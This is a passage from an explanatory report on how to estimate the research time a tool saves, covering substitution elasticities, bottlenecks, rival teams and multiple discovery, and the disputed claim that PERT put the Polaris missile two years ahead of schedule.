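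### A ceiling or a drag?

Amdahl's law treats the rest of the work as fixed, but researchers with enough computing power may be able to simulate some experiments instead of running them.

Economists describe this kind of substitution with a *constant-elasticity production function*. For two inputs *A* and *B* of equal weight, it is:

output = (½*A*^*r* + ½*B*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is exactly 1, *r* is zero and the formula doesn't work, so economists use the value it approaches, the square root of *A* × *B*.

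Let *A* be calculation and *B* be experiments. One unit of each gives an output of 1. If σ is 0.5, *r* is −1, and a tenfold increase in calculation with no change in experiments raises output to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82. The table gives the result for other elasticities.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the calculation | Output with 100 times the calculation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
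| 0.9 | 2.94 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30 | none |

When the elasticity is below 1, *r* is negative, so the term for calculation shrinks towards zero as calculation grows. Output then approaches a ceiling set by the term for experiments. When the elasticity is 1 or more, output has no ceiling, but the shortage of experiments makes it grow more slowly than calculation does.

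If output here means the amount of research done per year, then with ten times the calculation, research that would have taken 10 years takes 5.5 years at an elasticity of 0.5, 3.2 years at 1 and 2.3 years at 2.

How far the elasticity is below 1 matters as much as whether it is below 1. At 0.9 the gain has a ceiling, but it is so high that a tenfold improvement in the tool gives almost the same result as at 1. The elasticity also tends to rise with time. A laboratory that gets a faster computer can't replace many experiments within a week, but over ten years it might build simulations good enough to replace most of them.

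Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call tasks *weak links* when the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of inverting a matrix (a grid of numbers), which computers can do almost instantly, though people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

### What people do about bottlenecks

These formulas hold everything fixed except the tool. In practice, people change what they do when one part of the work becomes easy.

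The simplest change is to move staff. Suppose 10 people calculate and 10 build apparatus, and each result needs equal amounts of both kinds of work. A machine then makes calculation ten times faster. If the calculators can't build apparatus, the number of results doesn't rise. If they can, about 2 people keep calculating, 18 build, and the team gets 1.82 times as many results. Amdahl's law gives the same answer because it assumes that the time saved on one step goes into the others. That assumption may be too optimistic for a laboratory of specialists.

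A team without the tool would have adapted too. In the first example, it might have chosen a simpler design that needed only 3 years of calculation by hand. It would then have finished in year 5, the same year as with the machine, so the machine would have given the team a better instrument but saved no time.

People also take on harder problems when they have a faster tool. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) pointed out that scientists who get a faster computer rarely run the same problem on it, and instead add detail until the run takes about as long as before. On three problems in engineering and physics, a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories achieved speed-ups of between 1,016 and 1,021. The sequential part of the work was 0.4% to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's law predicts speed-ups of only about 110 to 200.

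Gustafson got the larger numbers by calculating how long a single processor would have taken to solve the enlarged problem, using the formula given above for a share *q* of the time with the tool. This has the same weakness as the social saving, because nobody with a single processor would have attempted the enlarged problem. For a research programme, Gustafson's figure is the right one if the result needed the extra detail, but if a rough calculation would have been enough, the speed-up is closer to Amdahl's. The same question comes up with computing in the hydrogen bomb programme.

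The share of work that a tool can do may also grow. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI, and assumes they must still do the non-routine part of a job themselves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models automated AI research and assumes that this part shrinks as the AI improves. If it does, a forecast of time saved based on today's *p* could be much too low.

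Shortening the bottleneck often saves more time than making the fast step even faster. *Between Spark and Silicon* gives an invented example in which a change to a chip design takes 100 units of time: 20 to produce, 10 to review and 70 to check. Producing the change 20 times faster reduces the total to 81. If engineers could also safely reuse three quarters of their earlier checks, at a cost of 4 units of record-keeping, the total would fall to 32.5. Reusing the checks without the faster tool would bring the total to 51.5, a saving of 48.5 units, compared with 19 from the faster tool alone.

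A faster step may just create a queue at the next one. If engineers start sending 40 designs a month to a test rig that can handle 10, each new design waits longer than the last unless someone discards the weak ones first.

Bottlenecks are easier to relieve in some fields than in others. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI may speed up some disciplines more than others for this reason, and gives the example of biotechnology, where companies already sell single stages of research as a service. Spending more money can also relieve a bottleneck. According to the computer's calculations, the project at DuPont's chemical plant could finish two months sooner at no extra cost, and another two months sooner for 1% more in direct costs, because so few jobs needed hurrying. Nobody ran the project on that schedule, and the first two months may only have been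 padding in the original estimate. Still, if a manager could have saved two months for 1% more, a tool that saved the same two months was not worth much.

People don't always find a way around a bottleneck. Amdahl said of those in computers, "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks."

### Reverse salients

*The Direction of Technological Change* (Rosenberg, 1969) argued that when one part of a system gets ahead of the rest, inventors can see from the imbalance what to work on next. In the early 1890s, for example, bicycle makers began using a new forming tool that shaped the outside of wheel hubs faster than their drills could bore out the inside. They couldn't get the full benefit of the new tool until they adopted a drill that gunmakers already used for barrels. A channel in this drill carried oil to its tip, which cooled the cutting edge and cleared away the chips.

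Other bottlenecks took much longer to fix. In 1900 Frederick Taylor and his colleagues exhibited cutting tools made of a new steel alloy, which could cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute. The previous limit for heavy cuts was about 20. But existing lathes couldn't run that fast or stand the strain, and manufacturers spent much of the next decade redesigning them. Somebody solved the problem in both cases, which may bias the evidence, because historians are less likely to record imbalances that nobody fixed. Rosenberg himself wrote that historical examples prove nothing on their own.

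In 1983 Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, called the lagging part of a system a *reverse salient*, a military term for a section of a battle line that has fallen behind the rest. His main example was Thomas Edison's direct-current system, which could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost. According to Dedehayir (2009), in *Bibliometric study of the reverse salient concept*, Edison tried a three-wire circuit, different generator arrangements and storage batteries. These helped, but solving the problem meant replacing direct current with alternating current.

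A reverse salient is nearly the same as a *bottleneck*, with two differences. Dedehayir says a bottleneck may need no attention if people are happy with the current output, whereas a reverse salient holds the system back from a goal. A reverse salient can also be an organisation or a law. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, describes London early in the twentieth century, when 65 electricity companies and authorities supplied current at 10 different frequencies. British engineers and equipment were good, and Hughes blames laws that protected the boundaries of local governments, so a better generator would have done little for London.

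Progress in one part of a system can turn another part into a reverse salient, a component that holds back the rest. Magnetic compasses worked well on wooden ships but went wrong on iron ones full of electric motors, while longer-range guns made errors in direction more serious. Elmer Sperry and other inventors responded with the gyrocompass, which does not depend on magnetism. In a passage quoted in *Reading :: Networks of Power* (Spinuzzi, 2004), Hughes says that managers often fail to foresee such problems. Forecasts that count only known bottlenecks will therefore tend to be too optimistic.

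When people fix one bottleneck after another, it becomes hard to say which improvement saved the time. In the first example, a new process that makes the materials in 1 year instead of 3 would save nothing on its own, because everybody would still be waiting for the calculation. The machine on its own would save 1 year. Together they would cut the programme from 6 years to 3. Without the machine, the programme would have taken 6 years, so the machine's makers can say that it saved 3. Without the new process, it would have taken 5, so the inventors of the process can say that they saved 2. Both claims are correct, but they add up to 5 years when the total saving was 3, which is a good reason not to add up claims of time saved by different tools.

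### Finding the slack, the share and the elasticity

To find the slack in a real programme, historians need to know when each step began and ended, and which other steps it had to wait for. *Between Spark and Silicon* stresses that adding up how long each step took is not enough, because a result may have been ready long before anybody could use it. The most useful evidence is often the date the tool produced its result and the date somebody used it. If a finished calculation went unused for eight months while a workshop made the parts, it had at least eight months of slack.

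Participants' memories are much less reliable than dated records. Even DuPont's professional schedulers, working on a live project, missed three of the seven critical deliveries. Plans are not much better, since about 40% of the plan for that plant changed within months. IBM also warned that people find it hard to give realistic estimates when they know the deadline. Progress reports are more reliable, and programmes that followed IBM's advice should have produced one every two weeks.

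Even accurate dates can overstate how long a step needed to take, because people tend to use the time they have. If the materials team knew that the calculation would take 4 years, the team might have spent 4 years on its own work even if it could have finished sooner. The recorded length of a step with slack is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the time it needed.

To estimate *p*, researchers need to know how the time was divided before the tool arrived, or in a similar programme that never had it. Diaries and laboratory notebooks are better sources than a survey, and a survey is better than a guess. The share should be measured in calendar time, because a step that took 40% of the staff's hours might have accounted for 10% of the programme's length, or for none of it if it ran alongside something slower.

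The elasticity is the hardest of the three to measure, because it describes what researchers would do with a different mix of inputs. Estimating it requires cases in which the mix varied, for instance because computing became cheaper or one laboratory had far more of it than another. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu published what they describe as the first such estimate for computing power and researchers' labour in advanced AI. In their main model, one could easily replace the other. When they allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, the elasticity fell to about zero. The data were limited, and they plan to run randomised trials.

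Even a good estimate of the elasticity may not apply to a large change. Researchers make the easiest substitutions first, so an elasticity measured when computing grew by 20% is probably too high for a tenfold increase. With so little evidence, a range is better than a single figure. For the ten-year programme above, ten times as much calculation would save 4.5 years at an elasticity of 0.5 and 7.7 years at an elasticity of 2.

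## Would someone else have got there soon anyway?

A tool can remove a team's worst bottleneck and still make the result available only slightly sooner, because another team may have been about to reach it without the tool. Estimating the time saved therefore requires estimating when the next team would have finished.

Suppose several teams want the same result and each has a 10% chance a year of reaching it, spread evenly over the year, however long it has already been trying. A single team takes 1/0.1 = 10 years on average. If the teams succeed or fail independently, their rates add, so the first of four teams succeeds after an average of 1/0.4 = 2.5 years. Now suppose a tool triples the rate of any team that has it.

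| Teams | Combined rate per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| One, without the tool | 0.1 | 10 years |
| One, with the tool | 0.3 | 3.3 years |
| Four, none with the tool | 0.4 | 2.5 years |
| Four, one with the tool | 0.6 | 1.67 years |
| Four, all with the tool | 1.2 | 0.83 years |

The tool saves 6.7 years if one team works alone, but only 0.83 years, or ten months, if that team has three rivals who lack it. If all four teams get the tool, it saves 1.67 years. The speed-up factor is then 3, the same as for the lone team, but four teams would have taken only 2.5 years without the tool.

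When one of the four teams has the tool, that team wins half the time, and the tool then saves an average of 1.67 years. The other half of the time, a rival wins on the same day it would have anyway, so the tool saves nothing. The average over all cases is 0.83 years. Historians mostly write about tools whose users won, so they will tend to see the larger figure of 1.67 years.

### Removing a team or removing the winner

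How much later a result would have come without a particular team depends on when we choose the team. If we remove one of the four at the start, before anybody knows who will win, the average wait without the tool rises from 2.5 years to 3.3, a delay of 0.83 years. If we instead remove the winner after the race, the average delay is 3.3 years, because the other three teams still had nothing on the day the winner succeeded, and at a combined rate of 0.3 a year they needed that much longer on average.

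The two figures are consistent, because a team chosen at the start has a one in four chance of winning, and a quarter of 3.3 years is 0.83. A funder deciding whether to support a fourth team needs the 0.83-year figure, while a historian judging a famous winner needs the 3.3-year one. The 3.3 years is an average, and the actual gap varies widely. There is a 26% chance that another team finishes within a year of the winner, and a 5% chance that no other team finishes within ten years.

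A constant yearly chance of success suits problems that depend on a lucky idea, but other work is more predictable. Suppose each team needs between 9 and 11 years, with every length equally likely. The first of four teams then finishes after 9.4 years on average and the second after 9.8, so removing the winner delays the result by only about five months. But if a tool makes one team three times faster, that team finishes after 3.3 years on average, which saves 6.1 years despite the three rivals. Having many rivals limits how much time a tool can save only if one of them might get lucky and finish early.

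### Lists of multiple discoveries

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) contains the best-known evidence about rivals, a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and that it doesn't depend on any single inventor. In a passage quoted by Kelly (2010), they name six men who each claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway, and ask, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

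In most of the 148 cases, the discoveries came within the same decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*. That is close together in the history of civilisation, but a gap of up to ten years is longer than most of the delays in this report. INSEAD Knowledge recounts that critics later attacked the list as vague about what counts as the same discovery.

By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had assembled more than 260 cases of multiple discovery. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his proposal that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, the discoveries that need explaining are the *singletons*, which only one person made. Merton's answer, as Brooke summarises it, is that singletons are forestalled multiples. Scientists worry so much about priority because they know that others are close behind, and those others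 give up once somebody publishes.

That is plausible, but it makes the claim very hard to refute, since even a discovery with no known rival counts as support. Better evidence comes from the chemist Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death and were made again by other scientists. His case is about as close as we can get to seeing what would happen without the first discoverer. It shows that others eventually made the same discoveries, but not that they made them soon.

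We also can't learn how common rivals are from a list of successes, because it leaves out the discoveries that had none. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) took about 190 major inventions of 1800 to 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looked for rivals to each. For 105 (55%), more than one person had worked on the idea or at least described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. For 72 (38%), at least two people succeeded or came close. These counts suggest that the legal scholar Mark Lemley goes too far in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* when he writes that two or more teams invented almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time.

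Some of the rivals Potter counts reached an invention at nearly the same time. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce, for example, both patented integrated circuits in 1959. But Potter also counts Julius Lilienfeld as a rival to Bell Labs, which filed its transistor patent in 1948. Although Lilienfeld patented something like a transistor in 1926, he almost certainly could not have built one with the materials of the time, so we can learn very little from his patent about how soon transistors would have come without Bell Labs. Having many rivals does not guarantee a quick result either. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831.

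### How often a rival is close behind

Other researchers have started with a whole field's papers or patents, counted how many had a rival, and found far lower rates. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several of these studies. In one, Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 scientists and mathematicians in 1966. Rivals had beaten 63% of them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% on the project they were working on at the time. If they were halfway through those projects on average, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%. The rate looks lower still for American patents. Between 1998 and 2014 the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, about one for every 5,000 patents it granted.

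The most detailed evidence comes from structural biology, where teams work out the shapes of proteins. Journals require them to upload each finished structure to the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it secret until publication, usually for two to six months. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the upload dates to find teams that had finished the same or a very similar structure before a competitor published it. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 5% of all projects.

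In one of these races, a team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team uploaded its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden, and released it on 19 June, nine weeks before Leiden. Without the Irvine team, the structure would have been released about nine weeks later. Knowing which team started first may therefore be little help in predicting which will finish first.

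How often researchers are scooped gives a rough estimate of how long a result would be delayed without them. Clancy assumes that a project takes a year, that somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing the same result in that time, and that this chance would stay the same each year if the original team gave up. On these assumptions, the probability that nobody publishes the result in the next 20 years is between 0.97^20 and 0.98^20, or 54–67%.

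Structural biology probably has more redundancy than that. Hill and Stein put the chance of being scooped at about 3%, but they count only scoops in the few months between upload and release. If that period averages four months, 20 years contains 60 of them, and the probability that nobody else publishes falls to 0.97^60, or 16%. This calculation assumes that the risk is the same for every protein. If all the risk fell on a tenth of the projects, nobody else would publish the other nine tenths.

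The risk of being scooped is higher for results that people expect to matter, because more people look for them. Structures in the races received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. In related work by Hill and Stein, which Clancy describes, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy suggests that an important idea might have a 10% chance each year of being found by someone else, which would leave only a 12% chance that nobody else finds it within 20 years. The higher risk for important ideas probably explains much of the difference between Potter's 38% and the 2–3% found for ordinary papers, though Potter also searched for rivals across much longer periods.

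### Why runners-up are a poor guide

Even when we know who came second, the gap between the two finish dates can mislead, partly because people mostly record a multiple discovery when the finish was close. *Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) describes an automated method for finding simultaneous discoveries, which looks for pairs of papers that other scientists keep citing together in the same brackets. It found 10,927 pairs, many of which appeared back to back in the same issue of a journal. The method is useful for comparing what happened to two versions of one idea, but it can't find a rival who would have finished four years later.

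The four-team race shows how large this bias can be. If historians recorded a multiple only when the second team finished within a year of the first, they would record 26% of races, with an average gap of less than six months. The average gap across all races, if the losers had all kept going, is 3.3 years.

But the losers often stop or change what they are doing. Hill and Stein looked separately at teams that had collected their data but not yet uploaded a structure when a rival published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to get from data to upload than teams that had already uploaded when they lost. They added more structures and more analysis of what the protein does, and they were more likely to start from the winner's structure. The extra work makes a loser's finish date too late as an estimate of when it would have finished without a rival, and the borrowed structure may make it too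 early.

Patents show the same kind of reaction. The American patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted them, but around 2000 it began to publish most of them after 18 months. In a study that Clancy cites, earlier publication led to 5–15% fewer later applications that overlapped with pending ones. Presumably some inventors saw that someone else had applied first and stopped working on the same idea.

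Copying creates the opposite problem by making a singleton look like a multiple. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Potter notes that Hancock apparently began after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working out how it was made. If so, Hancock's work is almost no evidence of when vulcanised rubber would have arrived without Goodyear. A rival may also speed up because someone is chasing it, which makes the case of Celera and the human genome harder to interpret.

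The worst mistake in estimating time saved is to overlook that the runner-up used the same tool. Suppose all four teams have the tool. Taking it away from one raises the average wait from 0.83 years to 1 year, an increase of two months. Taking it away from all four raises the wait by 1.67 years, ten times as much. In structural biology, teams solved 91% of structures with X-ray crystallography, so the 1,611 races show that one crystallography team could often replace another, not that anything could have replaced X-rays. The same caution applies to the competing Navier–Stokes proofs of 2026, because AI did much of the work on both sides.

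Scientists' own sense of how close their rivals were doesn't help much either. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely a rival was to beat them between submission and publication. The average answer was 27%, nine times the actual rate. If a winner recalls that others were only months away, a historian should check that against the others' notebooks.

### How near is near-inevitable?

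Even people who think most discoveries would have come anyway believe they depend on researchers' work. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, says that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He adds that we usually know who solved a problem but not how many people tried and failed. Nobody therefore knows how many scientists it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. If funders cut the number of teams to avoid duplication, a result that seemed inevitable might take a long time to arrive.

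The race model supports this. With a constant yearly chance of success, four teams working for 2.5 years use the same 10 team-years as one team working for 10 years, so the extra teams bring the result forward by 7.5 years without adding to the total work. In the predictable version of the model, four teams use almost 38 team-years to finish about seven months sooner than one team would. Merton drew the same distinction, and accepted that duplication may be wasteful on routine problems but not on basic ones.

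Merton also allowed for genius. He thought a great scientist does the work of many lesser ones, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them. In the model, that is a team with a rate of 0.3 competing against three teams with a rate of 0.1 each. Removing the exceptional team at the start doubles the average wait from 1.67 years to 3.3, while removing one of the ordinary teams adds only four months.

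The economic historian Joel Mokyr accepts most of this and still thinks that technology could have turned out very differently. Mokyr (2001), in *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, argues that multiple discoveries answer the wrong question. They show that an invention was very likely given what people already knew, but they don't show that people were bound to know it. If *T* is a technique and *S* is the knowledge behind it, then:

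P(*T*) = P(*T* given *S*) × P(*S*) + P(*T* without *S*) × P(no *S*)

If many people invented a technique independently, that is evidence that P(*T* given *S*) is high. Suppose it is 95%, but the knowledge *S* had only a 30% chance of appearing by a certain date. If nobody could have found the technique without that knowledge, the chance of having the technique by that date is 0.95 × 0.3, or about 29%, however many people invented it at once in actual history.

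Mokyr finds chance at three levels. A society may never acquire the knowledge, may acquire it without turning it into a technique, or may have the technique and choose not to use it. Mokyr's examples of the second are the strongest evidence against the idea that discoveries arrive soon after they become possible. Earlier societies had the technical means to produce wheelbarrows, spectacles, barbed wire and anaesthesia, but nobody thought of them. People adopted them enthusiastically once they saw them, so lack of demand can't explain the delay.

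Some discoveries were easier to make than others. Mokyr thinks somebody would have reached America without Columbus, given the ships and navigation of the fifteenth century, because it was there to be found. The germ theory of disease required microscopes, and Mokyr asks whether it was inevitable even with them.

Mokyr also points out that small uncertainties compound. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of following from the one before, the chance of completing all ten is 0.95^10, or 60%. But Mokyr acknowledges that this calculation leaves out time. If researchers who miss a step can try again in the next period with the same chance of success, ten steps take 10/0.95 = 10.5 periods on average, a delay of only half a period. The 40% chance of failure therefore matters a great deal only if a missed step sends research permanently down another path.

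There is some evidence that separated researchers take different paths. In studies that Clancy describes, citations to papers by enemy scientists fell by 85% after the First World War began, and the two sides' topics drifted further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built up whole areas that Americans had hardly touched. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years, and had asked everybody in America who might know the answer, before he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. But nobody has counted how many of the most important Soviet results had an American equivalent.

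Near-inevitability fits results that many people can see are valuable and that shared knowledge has put within reach, such as an integrated circuit or the structure of a well-known protein. Most organised research programmes have such goals, so when a result appears to have had no rivals, it is worth checking whether any rivals gave up. Mokyr's view better fits long chains of discoveries and discoveries that nobody was looking for. Lemley says that true singletons often come from an accident or an experimental mistake, and Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance people recognise only later. Potter's sample includes some of those, such as electrical induction, and still has a high rate of multiples, but Potter did not count them separately and calls the evidence weak.

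A tool can be hard to replace even when it makes the researchers who use it easy to replace. Between 1880 and 1900, bacteriologists identified a new disease-causing germ about every two years, and Mokyr thinks new experimental methods had made these discoveries relatively obvious. If one bacteriologist had missed a germ, another would probably have found it soon. But Mokyr traces all these discoveries back to the lenses that Joseph Lister, an amateur optician, designed around 1830, which cut average distortion in microscopes from 19% to 3%. To estimate how much time those lenses saved, we would need to know who else was close to making them.

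## What evidence shows that a tool was what made the difference?

Knowing how close the rivals were is only part of what an estimate of time saved requires. It draws on five kinds of record:

- *Dated schedules and their revisions.* A plan made before the tool arrived is often the closest thing we have to a finish date without it. But managers also revise plans because of money, politics or a change of goal, so we need to know why they made each revision.
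- *Logs of when people used the tool, and for what.* These show whether it did any work on the critical path.
- *The speed, accuracy and cost of the alternatives.* The figures should describe the alternatives as they were at the time, before later engineers improved them.
- *Failed attempts without the tool.* These show that people wanted the result, and often where they got stuck.
- *The state of rival teams on the day of the result.* This includes whether they had the same tool.

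Few programmes keep all five, and each gap weakens the estimate. We need a log of use to rule out that the tool saved nothing, and figures for the alternatives to put an upper limit on what it saved. Asking the participants doesn't fill these gaps very well, since programmers, for example, have misjudged how much AI changed their speed.

### What had to exist first

Failed attempts matter most when someone claims that a result had to wait for a particular tool. *Epistemic standards*, an essay by Jason Crawford on the blog The Roots of Progress, proposes a standard for such claims. Its main example is the computer, which Crawford thinks nobody could have built before the vacuum tube amplifier appeared in 1907. Vacuum tubes can switch an electric current without moving parts. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly used more than 17,000 of them in ENIAC, the first fully electronic computer, completed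 in 1945.

The evidence that vacuum tubes made the difference is unusually good. People badly wanted faster calculation, especially during the Second World War. Several teams had already tried to provide it, and at least one had finished a working, well-publicised machine that didn't rely on tubes, the Harvard Mark I. IBM built it from relays, which are switches moved by an electromagnet. ENIAC was about 600 times faster than the Mark I at division and over 2,000 times faster at multiplication because it used tubes instead of relays.

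The history of the computer is strong evidence that it needed vacuum tubes, but Crawford is less sure that it also had to wait for more reliable ones. ENIAC's engineers worried about tube failures, but some later said the problem was smaller than they had feared. Crawford also knows of no earlier team that tried to build a fully electronic computer and failed because its tubes kept burning out. Without such an attempt, we can't tell whether the tubes of 1910 or 1920 were too poor or whether nobody had thought of using them this way, so the evidence about how good the tubes had to be is weak.

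The argument also depends on what counts as a computer. Crawford counts only practical inventions, and treats the Mark I as a demonstration because it was probably not much faster than a person with a mechanical calculator. If any machine that could calculate automatically counts, the Mark I had already met the goal, and tubes saved no time.

Even if we accept Crawford's definition, we still don't know how much time the tube saved, because we don't know when the computer would have been built without it. The obvious replacement is the transistor, for which Bell Labs filed a patent only three years after ENIAC. But that three-year gap doesn't measure the time saved, because the people who developed the transistor drew on decades of experience with tube electronics, which they wouldn't have had in a world without tubes.

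Some people make the opposite claim, that an invention could have come much earlier than it did. Crawford thinks testing such a claim means checking every part, material and manufacturing process, because one missing item is enough to rule out the earlier date. He had described the *draisine*, a pedal-less forerunner of the bicycle, as a wooden machine with iron tyres, so it seemed that ancient craftsmen could have built one. Then Nick Szabo pointed out that the machine reportedly had brass ball bearings, a much newer technology that may have been essential for reducing friction.

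The parts also have to work well enough. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam-driven turbine in antiquity, but James Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times more torque (turning force), according to an analysis that Crawford cites. Some people conclude from Hero's turbine that the Romans could have had steam power, but the difference in torque counts against this.

Research programmes need the same check when somebody claims that getting a tool sooner would have produced a result sooner. If a team says it would have finished in 2010 with a machine that arrived in 2015, then its samples, staff, money and other instruments must also have been available by 2010. If one of those instruments arrived only in 2014, having the machine five years sooner would have let the work start at most one year sooner.

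The date the last precondition appeared is only the earliest possible date for the result. Crawford (2022) adds that an invention also needs a market, and that a delay needs explaining only if it is abnormally long. He wouldn't be surprised if, even in good conditions, a decade or more passed between a key technology and a product that uses it, or two or three decades between a scientific discovery and such a product. Inventors need time to hear about the new technology, raise money and run experiments. Assuming they would have finished as soon as the result became possible puts the counterfactual date too early.

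### Asking an AI model about many inventions

Checking one invention this carefully is slow, so Brian Potter, whose count of rival inventors appeared in the previous section, used the AI model Claude to examine systematically whether each of a wide range of inventions could have come earlier. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that most could not, and that useful technologies tended to appear quite soon after they became possible.

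The aeroplane, for example, needed an engine that was powerful for its weight. Such engines appeared around 1880, so the earliest feasible date for powered flight was the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and Marginal Revolution describes them as only just behind that date.

A gap of about 15 years is short in the history of technology but longer than many research programmes. If the model is right, the engine might have come several years later without delaying the Wrights. With a method that counts 15 years as almost no delay, we can't tell whether a tool saved a programme three years or ten.

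Potter's result bears on the dispute between Merton and Mokyr over how inevitable discoveries are. Mokyr's examples of ideas people missed for centuries, such as the wheelbarrow, look like exceptions if most inventions came soon after they became possible. But any list of inventions leaves out the ones nobody has thought of yet, which have the longest delays.

A model's judgment is weaker evidence than a dated document, because the model mostly repeats and combines existing writing. If every popular history of the bicycle omits the ball bearings, a model that learned from those histories may omit them too. Asking about hundreds of inventions doesn't cancel out such errors if they are all in the same direction. The model has also learned when each invention appeared, so it may pick preconditions that make the real date look natural. Historians can make the same mistake, but two historians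 are more likely to make different mistakes than two answers from one model are.

The precondition and its date are the useful part of the answer because other people can check them. Anyone can look up how much engines weighed in 1870 and whether earlier aircraft failed for lack of power. To find out how far to trust the rest, specialists could date a random sample of the inventions without seeing the model's answers. If the two sets of dates usually fell within five years of each other, the survey would be good evidence about inventions in general, though for any single invention it would still only be a guide to where to look.

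### PERT and the Polaris missile

PERT, the planning method that uses three time estimates for each step, owes much of its fame to a claim that it saved time. The US Navy developed it for Polaris, a nuclear missile that submarines could launch underwater. Rear Admiral William Raborn ran the programme from the Navy's Special Projects Office, which had to coordinate hundreds of main contractors and thousands of smaller ones.

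TIME's *The Company Doctors* (23 November 1959) made an early version of the claim. Before the missile had entered service, the article reported that Polaris would be operational in late 1960, two years ahead of schedule, "thanks largely to PERT". That week the Navy was flying a planeload of businessmen and scientists to Washington to see PERT, and most of the article profiled Booz, Allen & Hamilton, the consulting firm that had helped create it.

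The claim then spread. The Special Projects Office made a film about using PERT to finish two years early, which Periscope Film describes in *PERT Program & U.S. Navy Polaris Ballistic Missile Submarine Development*. Schoderbek wrote in *PERT/Cost* (1966) that PERT "is credited with" cutting two years from the project, but did not name anyone who had worked out that figure.

Whether Polaris was early depends on which schedule we compare it with. According to Smith's *Superpath* (2008), the Navy originally planned to test-launch a missile from a submarine in 1963 and deploy it on one in 1965. But that plan was for the Jupiter-S, which was 44 feet long and weighed 160,000 pounds. Carrying even four of them would have required an enormous submarine, and the Navy dropped the design.

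According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*, the laboratory got the job of designing the Polaris warhead in August 1957, when the target for the first operational missile was 1963. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on 4 October, and American officials asked whether the laboratory could deliver several years earlier. After successful tests, the defence secretary formally asked for the first warheads by October 1960. In *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*, a review of the missile programmes at the end of 1957, Defence Secretary Neil McElroy also gave October 1960 as the expected date for the first complete submarine and missile system.

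The submarine *George Washington* left on the first Polaris patrol on 15 November 1960, according to a student paper by Chao (2026), *From Technical Solution to Managerial Transformation*. The table compares that date with each schedule.

| Schedule | Planned date | Outcome in November 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan, for the larger Jupiter-S | 1965 | about 5 years early |
| Polaris before Sputnik | 1963 | about 3 years early |
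| Schedule implied by the TIME article | late 1962 | 2 years early |
| Polaris after Sputnik | October 1960 | roughly on time |

A tool can't have caused a gain that came before anybody used it. The U.S. Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) dates the start of the PERT project to 27 January 1958. By then the Navy had most or all of its new schedule. On 2 January the Atomic Energy Commission (1958) was already examining how to meet the "new" warhead dates the Defense Department had requested. In July 1958 the PERT team had a method and had begun to apply it to selected parts of the programme. The two-year gain therefore came mainly from the Navy's decision to hurry after Sputnik, which it made without PERT.

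A defender of PERT could reply that it helped the programme meet its ambitious date, which is harder than setting one. Schoderbek writes that development projects commonly ran over by a third to a half of their planned time. For the 33 months from January 1958 to October 1960, that would have meant a delay of 11 to 17 months. So PERT might have saved about a year by preventing delays, even though it played no part in choosing the date. But only part of that year could be credited to PERT, because other factors also helped keep Polaris on time. A review in DARJ (2011), a US defence acquisition journal, lists the programme's perceived strategic importance, its competent managers and a technical strategy that avoided fundamental advances.

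### Who used PERT?

PERT could save time by preventing delays only if it changed what somebody did. According to TIME, a computer calculated the chance that each component would be ready on time, and if the chance was only 10%, the Navy could add money and staff or find another way to do the job. This could plausibly save time, but TIME named no component that the Navy had put back on schedule this way.

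The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky tried to find out who had used PERT, and reported the results in *The Polaris System Development* (1972). In passages that Laufer and Russell (2014) quote, none of the contractors' executives interviewed had used PERT data. Many of them thought that the Navy's technical officers had. The technical officers denied it and named the programme evaluators, who named the Navy's representatives at the contractors' plants. The plant representatives also said it must have been someone else.

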